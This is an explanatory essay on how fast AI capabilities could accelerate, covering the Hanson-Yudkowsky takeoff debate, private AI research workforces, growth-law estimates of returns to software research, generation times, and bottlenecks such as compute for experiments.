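The forecast could also be wrong even if AI improves steadily, as *A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues. Suppose AI produces 1 per cent of world output, and AI's output quadruples every year while the rest stays the same. Total output would go from 100 to 103, 115, 163 and then 355. It would more than double in the fourth year, without having doubled over any earlier four-year period. World output could therefore appear to jump without any sudden change in AI. Such a jump would not show that one project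 was in control, since any number of companies could own the AI.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky's reply cites AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as well as chimpanzees and Bitcoin. AlphaGo added little to existing AI technology but played far better than expected from the trend. It is a real case of a sudden gain, but few people stood to make money from a slightly better Go program, and Christiano's argument is about products that many companies are trying to improve. Christiano still gives a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

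Christiano's forecast could be right even if the competitors are unequal. If powerful AI arrives gradually, rivals have time to respond, but they still need chips, money and access to the best methods.

### Buying hardware from specialists

In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* (2009), Hall argued that an AI trying to improve itself should usually do what it is best at, sell the results, and buy the rest. For example, an AI that is good at hardware should design chips for the market and buy better software.

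He supported this with a rough calculation. About 1 per cent of Americans were scientists or engineers, and he guessed that about 1 per cent of those worked in fields related to the mind, or about 30,000 people. Suppose together they improved AI as fast as chips improved under Moore's law. A single AI with the ability of one researcher would add only a thirty-thousandth to their effort. It would gain much more by working as an accountant and spending its salary on new hardware every year.

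Even as the AI got better at making chips, it would always be better off buying them from Intel, because Intel would be improving too, helped by the same fall in the cost of skilled work. Hall claimed that this would hold even if the AI spent everything it earned on improving itself, and even if the world had only 1 per cent as many researchers as he estimated.

Tim Tyler, who made a series of video essays on machine intelligence, broadly shares Hall's scepticism about a sudden takeoff but finds this argument unconvincing. In *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?*, he points out that a superintelligent system could have a huge income, so even a small share of it would pay for a great deal of research. The system would probably start by sharing technology with Intel, but if competition regulators blocked that deal, it might find Intel's progress too slow and develop its own chips.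 Some AI companies have done part of this. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips but pays other companies to manufacture them.

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, predicted that early human-level systems would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. He took the lack of powerful programming assistants as a sign that automatic programming was hard. Such assistants now exist, so the prediction has aged badly. His low estimate of how much an AI could contribute to research depends on that prediction, but his point about buying chips does not.

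### Companies as self-improving systems

Tyler argues that companies are already self-improving systems. A company uses its products, profits and experience to become better at what it does. Human brains are hard to upgrade, but a company can replace its workers with machines one at a time. Tyler expects the dominant self-improving systems of the future to grow out of companies or governments as machines take over more of their work. Unlike a project that tries to use only machines from the start, an organisation that starts with people can use human skills wherever they are still better, and it can own property and sign contracts.

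If he is right, self-improvement has no clear starting moment. Suppose Google built the first AI that could do all its own research. Someone could date its takeoff from Google's founding in the 1990s or from any number of later points. The arrival of "human-level" AI would not settle the date, because machines pass people in one field at a time. Computers were better than people at chess and at factoring large numbers long before they could hold a conversation. Tyler expects machines to be writing most of the code by the time the last person leaves the process, so progress will already be fast and removing that person will not speed it up much. People will also probably insist on reviewing the machines' work, which would slow progress.

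In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who made a similar point about Intel. Intel uses computers to design chips, and the chips make its computers better at designing the next ones. Yet Intel's growth had slowed as it got larger, and so had Google's. Naam concluded that a feedback loop does not always lead to runaway growth. Similarly, Toner and colleagues report that some observers see the use of AI in AI research today as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

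In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky answered Tyler by asking how much longer Intel's next chip would take if its engineers could use only computers from 1998. If the delay would be modest, then people are still doing the most important work, and the feedback loop in which better computers help produce better chips is weak. This is a better test than asking whether a loop exists. We can apply it to an AI company by asking how much its research would slow if staff had to use last year's models. The larger the slowdown, the less we can learn about that company from Intel's history.

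Even in his gradual picture, Tyler expects extremely rapid progress and says it could disrupt the balance of political and economic power. He also notes that secrecy can work. Intelligence agencies discovered public-key cryptography first and kept it secret, but university researchers later discovered it independently.

### A workforce that its owner need not sell

Hanson's case depends heavily on companies selling what they make. If UberTool kept its tools to itself, it would give up most of its income and miss out on its customers' improvements. But an AI company with an automated research workforce can use it to build the company's next model, and never offer it to anyone else. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that within a year or two, the effective workforce of each leading American AI company will grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of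 thousands, almost all of it AI.

Hall thought that unlimited self-improvement would require a whole community of AIs as good as research scientists, and he took this as a reason to expect slower progress. But a company that has one such AI can make a community by running copies of it. Hall also imagined all 30,000 researchers in the field resigning and using their salaries to rent computers for 30,000 AI replacements. If hardware and software both kept improving at the rate of Moore's law, after ten years the replacements would be doing the work of about 5 billion people. Hall meant this as an upper limit for the whole field, but if one company owned all the replacements, it would also own the field's research.

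The owner of an AI that can do research would still have a strong reason to sell it. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay from Epoch AI, argues that by the time AI can do a researcher's whole job, it will also be able to do most other jobs. Selling it to the rest of the economy would then be worth much more than using it only for research. A company that kept its AI private would lose money it could have spent on chips, and its rivals would earn that money instead. This argument is weaker if AI can do AI research long before it can do most other work, a possibility that Chan, Winter and colleagues take seriously.

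An advantage may also be worth more to a company that does not share it. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* (2026) argues that when a second company gets the same edge, the two split a smaller total value. It says that AI companies already keep new models for internal use longer than safety testing requires, while they develop the next generation. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* suggests that they may stop selling access to their best models and sell only products made with them. It cites strong competition from Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and from companies such as Google and Meta that are willing to forgo profit. So the competition that Hanson expects to keep builders level could also make them less willing to trade.

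A company can use its newest model internally and sell an older one. *Model access for third parties* lists this delayed release as one way a gap can open between the models companies use and those outsiders can buy, and describes it as less serious than never releasing the best models. Under either policy, customers fund the company's next round of research without receiving its latest results.

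Some of Hanson's forces would remain even if companies stopped selling their best models. Each company would still have to buy chips and electricity from suppliers that could also sell to its rivals, and its employees could still leave and take ideas with them. Most importantly, a rival with its own automated researchers would not need to buy anyone else's. Several companies could then advance together with very little trade between them, by making similar discoveries at about the same time. But only a small group of companies would have enough chips to run these automated researchers, and the rest of the economy might fall behind, so a much narrower group would advance together than Hanson had in mind.

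Copying would also have to be faster. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky imagined competing groups with brain emulations, computer models of particular human brains that can do those people's work. If the emulations thought ten thousand times as fast as people, a group that made a discovery fifty minutes before its rivals would have nearly a year of thinking time to build on it. AI companies are far from this speed because their systems must wait for experiments and training runs, but rivals will find it harder to close a gap of several months by copying if the leading company can do more in each month.

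Hanson accepted that emulations could break his usual pattern. If one group made the last breakthrough when computers were already cheap enough for emulations to cost far less than human workers, it could gain enormous wealth and use it however it liked. An emulation that almost works is not much use, so rivals might have little to sell until they solved the same problem. By contrast, companies have sold language models for years, even while the models were unreliable, and the income has helped several competitors keep developing them. This makes it less likely that one group will suddenly gain a private AI workforce.

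Yudkowsky also conceded that with some technologies, one competitor would pull ahead only if the others could not share its progress. He thought nanotechnology was probably like this, though he expected AI to favour a single winner even if everyone tried to share. If AI turns out to be more like nanotechnology, the outcome will depend heavily on what companies and governments expect of one another. Hanson warned that a "total tech war" begins as soon as a substantial group believes it has begun. A company that expects its rivals to keep their best systems private has good reason to do the same, and each company that does so reduces the trade that helps keep the others level.

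## The case that software research alone could keep accelerating

A private AI workforce would be worth far more to its owner if it could keep enlarging itself. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that this might happen. Once AI does all the work of AI research, better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which then write even better software. Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Eth and Davidson, made the same case in September 2026. They think this loop could radically speed up AI progress without new chips, provided the workforce grows fast enough to make up for new ideas getting harder to find.

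### How many researchers the chips could run

Language models produce text in tokens, chunks about the length of a short word. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough hardware to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in attempts lasting up to eight hours, roughly one researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. If that figure could be off by a factor of ten either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, while the leading companies employ thousands of human researchers.

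This estimate assumes that an AI as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's models, and that OpenAI would devote all its capacity for running models to the AI workforce, leaving none for customers. But even if that workforce were a hundred times smaller than the central estimate, it would still far outnumber the human staff.

The automated workforce would also grow. The price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, and much of that came from software. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that even at the current pace of improvement, an automated workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

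Some software improvements make a model cheaper to run, so a company can run more copies. Others make training more efficient, so the same training budget produces a more capable model. It is much less clear how many extra researchers a more capable model is worth. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would probably achieve little. A single brilliant researcher might be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. Most of the mathematical models leave out this difficulty because they measure research effort by the number of researchers.

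### The growth law

Most of this work uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity across a whole economy. Applied to AI software, it is:

*dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)*

Here *A* is the level of software, usually measured by its efficiency. If *A* is 1 today, it reaches 2 when the same performance takes half as much compute. *dA/dt* is how fast *A* rises, *R* is the amount of research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the scale.

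The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help at any given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they get less done per person, because they duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of software, *g*:

*g = δ R^λ A^(−β)*

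If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate halves each time software quality doubles. A field that relies on human researchers must therefore keep hiring to grow at a steady rate.

After full automation, the researchers are themselves software, so research effort rises in proportion to *A*. Write this as *R = kA*, where *k* depends on the fixed stock of chips. The growth rate becomes:

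*g = δ k^λ A^(λ−β)*

Each doubling of *A* now multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there are twice as many researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, which means that *r*, defined as λ/β, is above 1. If *r* is 1, software keeps growing at a steady exponential rate, and if *r* is below 1, growth slows.

The equation also gives the timing. Since *A* grows at the rate *g*, the growth rate itself changes at the rate (λ−β)*g*², and the solution is:

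*1/g(t) = 1/g(0) − (λ−β)t*

Suppose software is doubling once a year when AI research becomes fully automated, so *g*(0) is 0.69 a year and 1/*g*(0) is 1.44 years. If β is 1 and λ is 0.8, *r* is also 0.8 and 1/*g* rises by 0.2 every year, whereas if λ is 1.2, *r* is 1.2 and 1/*g* falls by 0.2 every year.

| Years since full automation | Doubling time, *r* = 0.8 | Software level, *r* = 0.8 | Doubling time, *r* = 1.2 | Software level, *r* = 1.2 |
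|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 1 | 12 months | 1 |
| 2 | 15 months | 3.4 | 9 months | 5.1 |
| 5 | 20 months | 14 | 4 months | 370 |
| 7 | 24 months | 30 | 11 days | 44 million |

With *r* at 1.2, 1/*g* reaches zero after 7.2 years and the software level becomes infinite. Nobody expects that to happen, and Chan, Winter and colleagues note that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical and computational limits. The early rows are more useful because they show that the two cases differ by a factor of only 1.5 after two years, so an observer with rough measurements might not be able to tell which was under way. In the case with *r* below 1, software still improves 30-fold in seven years, compared with 128-fold if it had kept doubling annually.

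The step *R = kA* holds only if AI does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general condition that also applies before full automation. Progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips if *r* multiplied by two other numbers is above 1. The first is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capabilities rise by 1 per cent, and the second is the percentage by which capabilities rise when software efficiency rises by 1 per cent. After full automation, assuming research effort grows in step with software, these two numbers multiply to 1, so the condition is that *r* exceeds 1.

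Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is still too weak. They calculate that each one-point rise in Epoch AI's index of capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents came out is 9 per cent, though they see evidence that the figure has been rising.

### Estimating *r* from the past

Researchers can estimate *r* before research is fully automated, because the equation also applies to human research. If research effort and software both grow at steady rates, *R^λ A^(−β)* must stay constant, so λ times the growth rate of research effort must equal β times the growth rate of software. *r* is therefore the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort, which is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of effort.

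In computer vision, for example, software efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) measured research effort by counting the people who published papers on the subject. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of the number of researchers gives an *r* of 1.45, which implies that this number doubled about every 13 months. A Bayesian method that allows for random variation in progress gives almost the same central estimate, 1.44. For reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, the same method gives 1.58.

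Ho and Whitfill applied the same method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of papers to measure effort. Their central estimates of *r* run from about 1.2 to 1.9, with language models highest. The 90 per cent interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold of 1. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so *r* could easily be below 1 in those fields.

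The intervals are wide because each field has only one figure for software progress, an average growth rate over several years. Computer chess has much better data. Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose developers have tested and published frequent improvements since 2013. Erdil and colleagues used 255 measurements of Stockfish's efficiency, and measured research effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, which puts *r* at 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15.

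This is weak evidence against acceleration, since 1 is little more than one standard error above the estimate. It may be more important as a warning about method. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent, so the simple ratio would have put *r* at 2.4, almost three times too high. The ratio is reliable only when both quantities have settled into steady growth. In computer vision and reinforcement learning, the careful method gives nearly the same answer as the simple one, but this is little reassurance, because with a single growth rate the careful method has little to correct.

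Chess also measures a somewhat different input, because a test is an experiment rather than a researcher. Full automation with a fixed stock of chips would multiply researchers without directly multiplying experiments. The possibility that a shortage of experiments would limit progress is a separate objection to the whole argument.

For the American economy as a whole, *r* is much lower. Productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year from 1948 to 2014 while research effort grew by 5.15 per cent, a ratio of 0.27. Erdil and colleagues could not show statistically from these data that research effort affected productivity at all. They could for Stockfish, although they call the evidence weaker than they would like. So the law that all these calculations rely on has had only modest support from data, even where people have tested it properly.

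### What could push the estimates up or down

Counting papers misses ideas from neighbouring fields, such as the transformer's "residual connections", which came largely from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore also tried measuring effort inside one company. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They estimate that software efficiency grew threefold a year. They give compute about two-thirds of the weight in research effort, in line with its share of research spending. On these figures, research effort doubled about 1.7 times a year and software efficiency 1.6 times, so *r* is just below 1.

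This method leaves out academic research, although OpenAI also uses ideas from universities. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would lower the estimated growth in research effort and raise the estimate of *r*.

The rate of software progress matters even more. Cunningham and colleagues list recent estimates ranging from 2.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training at the largest scale, to tenfold a year, for the whole process of building a model. With OpenAI's inputs held the same, 2.5-fold progress would give an *r* of about 0.8, and tenfold progress would give about 2. This disagreement alone is therefore enough to move *r* across the threshold. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) treats efficiency separately from the range of tasks AI can do and estimates the return on efficiency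 at 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

One strong reason to think the estimates are too high is that compute grew very quickly during the years they cover, and some of what looks like better software may have depended on that growth. The transformer, for example, brings large gains when a developer trains a model with a great deal of compute, but relatively small gains at low compute. If the stock of chips stopped growing, researchers might find fewer improvements of this kind. Chan, Winter and colleagues accept this, but give reasons why *r* could be higher. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, better tools for the model to use, and whatever a more intelligent researcher can do that a larger number of ordinary ones can't.

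Ho and Whitfill conclude that more statistical analysis of the same data will not settle the matter, and they propose experiments instead. For example, a company could measure how much of its software progress comes from better data by controlling which data and algorithms go into each model. A reader who commented on a repost of their essay on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted this approach and preferred studying the obstacles to automating particular research tasks, such as AI systems' difficulty in learning from few examples. Studying those obstacles would help show when full automation might arrive, but not what *r* will be afterwards.

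The estimates for AI itself mostly fall between a little below 1 and about 2. Continued acceleration is therefore a serious possibility, but the data are too poor to forecast it confidently.

### Ten times faster in a year and a half

Chan, Winter and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate how quickly progress could speed up. Averaged across the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so *r* is about 1.4 and λ−β is 0.39. Each time software doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last one.

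For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software has to double about 8.5 times, which the calculation rounds up to nine. It assumes the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how fast software is making training more efficient. The second then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth about two weeks. All nine take about 17 months. By then, software would improve as much in five weeks as it does in a year at today's pace.

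The calculation starts from full automation, holds λ and β constant while software improves several hundredfold, and leaves out any delay from shortages of compute or data. However, it assumes that progress starts at today's pace, which is conservative because replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AI researchers might speed up progress immediately.

The weakest number is λ. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if adding researchers made each one more productive. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic. They say the data cannot separate λ from β, and hope the ratio, *r*, is still about right. But the ratio only determines whether progress accelerates, while the difference, λ−β, determines how quickly. If λ were 1 and *r* stayed the same, β would be 0.72, the difference would shrink to 0.28, and the tenfold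 speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17.

The timing also depends on the starting pace. If software efficiency grows threefold a year, the figure Ho and Whitfill used for language models, the first doubling takes seven and a half months instead of four and a half. The tenfold speed-up then takes about 29 months, or more than three years if λ is also 1. These changes delay the acceleration but don't prevent it. With the values from computer chess, however, there would be no acceleration, because each doubling would take 6 per cent longer than the last.

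"Ten times faster" also refers only to software. Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, published a simulation of the same process in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. The paper assumes that half of recent AI progress came from better software and half from more compute. If that is right and the stock of chips stops growing, software has to improve twice as fast to keep AI progress at its present rate, and a tenfold speed-up in software would make AI progress about five times as fast.

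Finally, Jones's equation was meant for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Here it has to describe a workforce that grows many times over in a year. The equation doesn't limit how much research can happen at once, so with enough researchers it allows any amount of progress in any length of time. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, the researcher who led work on OpenAI's first GPT models, could not make infinite progress in five minutes. They would still have to run experiments and wait for results, and some discoveries have to come before others.

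### How long one trip round the loop takes

Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), examines how this waiting changes the mathematics. Under the growth law, every improvement, however small, enlarges the workforce immediately. In reality, AI researchers have to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time".

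The difference is large even in the earlier example with *r* at 1.2. If the workforce benefits from better software only once every three months, about the length of a large training run, and everything else stays the same, software is 4.2 times better after two years instead of 5.1 times. After five years it is about 100 times better instead of 370, and after seven years about 4,000 times better instead of 44 million. Growth still speeds up, but it no longer becomes infinite at 7.2 years or any other date.

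Ord proves that in any such loop, capability can become infinite by a finite date only if infinitely many trips round the loop fit into a finite time and the gains from those trips add up to more than any limit. The first condition requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough. Halving it each time is quick enough, as in Chalmers's speed explosion. But if the trips take a year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit, even though the trips become as short as anyone likes.

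Larger gains on each trip around the loop can't make capability infinite in a finite time if the loop shortens too slowly. If capability squared itself once a year, starting from 2, it would go to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. This is far faster than exponential growth, and the time capability takes to double shrinks towards zero. Capability would still be finite on any given date, because only finitely many trips would have happened by then and each adds a finite amount. If the loop shortens quickly enough, capability can reach infinity even if the gains become tiny, such as 1 on the first trip, a half on the second, a third on the third and so on.

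Earlier models had mostly treated faster-than-exponential growth and growth towards a vertical asymptote as the same thing. They are the same in the law *dA/dt = kA^r*, where Ord uses *r* for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, rather than for λ/β. In other equations, even continuous ones, growth can be faster than exponential without having an asymptote. This happens, for example, if the rate of improvement is proportional to *A* log *A*. Ord thought such growth would be little more than a curiosity if the loop were continuous, but he regards it as the default once each trip around the loop takes time.

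Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can rewrite the software around it, such as its instructions and tools, in seconds, but he expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that repeatedly make training faster, so that each generation arrives sooner than the last. They did not suggest that this could go on forever either, so Ord's result corrects the mathematics more than it contradicts their view.

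The length of training runs does affect the tenfold calculation, even though nothing in that calculation becomes infinite. The ninth doubling takes two weeks, much less than a large training run does today. Progress could be that fast if most improvements made existing models cheaper to run, because a company can use such improvements almost at once, or if each new model were many times better than the last. But if progress requires a series of new models that are each only modestly better, the doublings can't get that short unless training runs do too.

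Ord finds one sequence particularly plausible. At first, AI improves exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the time needed to develop each generation falls towards what machine speed allows, and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once that time cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Eventually it levels off, perhaps because the software approaches the best that the available chips or data allow. That ceiling might be well below the limits of intelligence.

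This sequence could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then held steady, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. Ord adds that the usual models describe a "labour explosion", because they count how many researchers the chips can run. AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, so he regards those models as something of a lower bound.

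His result also makes *r* less informative than it first appears. Every estimate of *r* covers a limited range of past progress, but whether there is an asymptote depends on the whole range of future progress. An estimate above 1 is evidence for an explosion, but later changes in the returns or in the length of the loop could reverse the conclusion. Ord therefore wants companies to measure their generation times as well, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

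## The case that bottlenecks will limit the acceleration

Jones's growth law has one input, research effort, and after full automation that effort grows as fast as the software does. But AI companies also need experiments, data and time, and AI may be unable to do some of their work for years. Anything that doesn't grow with the AI workforce could hold back the rest. Naam (2026) is sceptical of recursive self-improvement in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, as he was when he pointed out that Intel's feedback loop had not run away. Sceptics can still expect AI to do most of the work of building AI. They claim that research will speed up and then settle at a steady, faster pace.

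### The slowest tenth of the work

Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 days, and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of it 100 times faster. Those 90 days shrink to 0.9 while the other ten stay the same, so the project takes 10.9 days, about nine times faster than before. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take ten days, so the speed-up can never be more than tenfold. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a program gains from extra processors.

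Once AI is fast, making it faster adds little to the overall speed-up. Going from 100 times human speed to 1,000 times would raise the overall speed-up only from 9.2 times to 9.9 times. If AI instead learned to do half of the remaining ten days' work, still at 100 times human speed, the overall speed-up would be almost 17 times.

The same arithmetic explains why large gains for programmers have produced much smaller gains in AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI* roughly estimates that engineering at one company is 1.6 times as fast with AI, and overall AI progress 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of AI progress. In a July note, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, guessed that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as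 productive for research as a whole to go twice as fast.

Cunningham and colleagues expect uneven gains, because AI will help with some parts of building a model much more than others. Suppose two steps each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that step's compute by a factor of 100 reduces the total by just under half, and improving it further saves almost nothing. Some steps also have a low ceiling. If a piece of code uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity, its efficiency can at most double. The result might be a "growth spurt", which looks like the start of an explosion until the easy gains run out. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI may help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and least with designing new architectures.

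### How well one input can replace another

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions. In practice, a company short of one input can often use more of another. Researchers who can't get enough chips might think for longer and run fewer, better-designed experiments.

Economists measure this flexibility with the substitution elasticity, σ. Suppose wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute. If a company responds by using 2 per cent more compute per researcher, σ is 2. If it uses 0.5 per cent more, σ is 0.5. If it needs a fixed amount of compute for each researcher whatever the price, σ is zero.

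In a simple version of the standard formula, labour *L* and compute for experiments *K* have equal weight, and research effort *F* is:

*F = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))*

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of *KL*. In the table, both inputs start at 1, then labour increases while compute for experiments stays fixed.

| Increase in labour | Effort if σ = 0 | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
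|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 times | 1 | just under 2 | 100 | 2,550 |

When σ is below 1, adding labour can raise effort only up to a ceiling. That ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1, from twice the original effort at a σ of 0.5 to 512 times at 0.9. So a σ slightly below 1 would rule out endless acceleration but still allow an enormous one.

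### When the human share keeps shrinking

Amdahl's law also assumes that the share of work AI can do is fixed, but in a feedback loop that share grows as AI improves. In Tadepalli's model, AI never quite does all of the research, so whether humans remain a bottleneck depends on how fast their share shrinks.

Let α be the share of tasks AI can do and *L* the number of human researchers, who concentrate on the tasks that AI cannot do. Even with unlimited AI labour, research effort cannot exceed:

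*L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))*

Here σ describes how well one research task can make up for another. If σ is zero and AI does 90 per cent of the tasks, the limit is 10*L*, the same tenfold limit as in Amdahl's law. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, from an Epoch AI model of automation, which raises the limit to about 370*L*. The tenfold limit therefore depends heavily on the assumption that research tasks must be done in fixed proportions.

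Automating more tasks raises this limit, but the company also needs enough AI labour to get near it. With a fixed stock of chips, AI labour grows only if AI becomes more efficient, doing more work with the same compute. Without that, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks as AI learns to do them. If AI becomes more efficient but learns no new tasks, progress depends more and more on the few tasks people still have to do. An explosion requires both kinds of improvement, and each has to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

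Tadepalli gives each kind of improvement a return, defined like *r*. The efficiency return counts doublings of AI's efficiency, and the capability return counts doublings of the human limit. Both must be above 1 for progress to accelerate, and the lower one determines how it accelerates in the long run.

The efficiency return of 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) is the growth rate of efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, divided by the growth rate of research staff, about 2.4-fold a year, with both converted to continuous rates. The efficiency growth rate combines four estimates that disagree widely.

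Tadepalli bases the capability return on METR's "time horizon", the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software and the rest to extra compute. Tadepalli then uses the spread of human working time across short and long tasks to estimate that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that AI could not yet do. The estimated capability return is 3.45, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.60 to 8.22, so doubling research effort raises the human limit about 11-fold.

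Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times, with inputs drawn from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. In 49 per cent of the runs, both returns were above 1. Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an explosion, since different ranges would give a different percentage. A more robust result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of the runs. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

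If this is right, tasks that are hard for AI will slow progress less than sceptics suppose, and the cost of running AI will slow it more. But the capability estimate measures a task's difficulty by its length. An experienced researcher might need only an afternoon to decide which idea deserves a month of computing time, and AI might still make such decisions badly after it can handle month-long programming projects. If most of the remaining work is like that, the time horizon could keep doubling while the human share of the work hardly shrinks. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that fast enough automation can overcome such bottlenecks, at least when hardware improves along with software. They know of no data on which tasks will stay hard.

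The model also treats an AI with better research judgement than any person as just a more efficient worker, which may understate the AI's effect. Tadepalli notes that the model includes only the compute that runs the AI researchers and leaves out the compute they need for experiments, one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

### Four companies and two opposite answers

Experiments use a great deal of compute. Denain and Wu describe a long process before the final training run, in which companies test ideas at various scales, generate artificial data and train models they never release. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. If the number of AI researchers grows while the compute for experiments stays fixed, each researcher has less of it.

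Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether labour can make up for a shortage of compute. They estimated σ from the spending decisions of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The companies did not all exist for the whole period, so the data contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

They applied the definition of σ directly, measuring how much more compute per employee the companies used as compute became much cheaper relative to wages over those years. Staff numbers came from a business database, and compute prices from chip rental rates. Wages came from company accounts where available, and otherwise mostly from job advertisements and salary websites. They had almost no data on how much compute went to research. One press report put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a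 third of its spending on training, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year.

In the first model, researchers need compute of any kind. The companies responded to cheaper compute by using far more of it per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34). If that estimate is right, compute and labour are good substitutes, and an automated workforce could keep speeding up research with a fixed stock of chips.

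In the second model, researchers need experiments close in size to the best current models. Those models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of compute got cheaper. Companies still increased their spending on experiments relative to wages, which suggests that they couldn't use more researchers in place of experiments. The estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they also get more experiments.

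A σ below 1 would rule out a software-driven explosion unless each improvement made the next one easier to find. If improvements did get easier to find, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI's help, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two models. The first has better data behind it, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should have left σ unchanged. Instead, σ fell from 2.58 to about zero. The second model accounts for the growth in training runs but depends much more heavily on the one-third ratio. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of full-sized experiments a company can run never changes. The model is supposed to show how companies trade such experiments against labour, but the data contain no real measurement of how many they ran. Whitfill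 and Wu warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

The later estimate that OpenAI used nine-tenths of its research and development compute for experiments casts doubt on the ratio, even for the one company and year it came from. An error in the ratio would matter little if it were the same every year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

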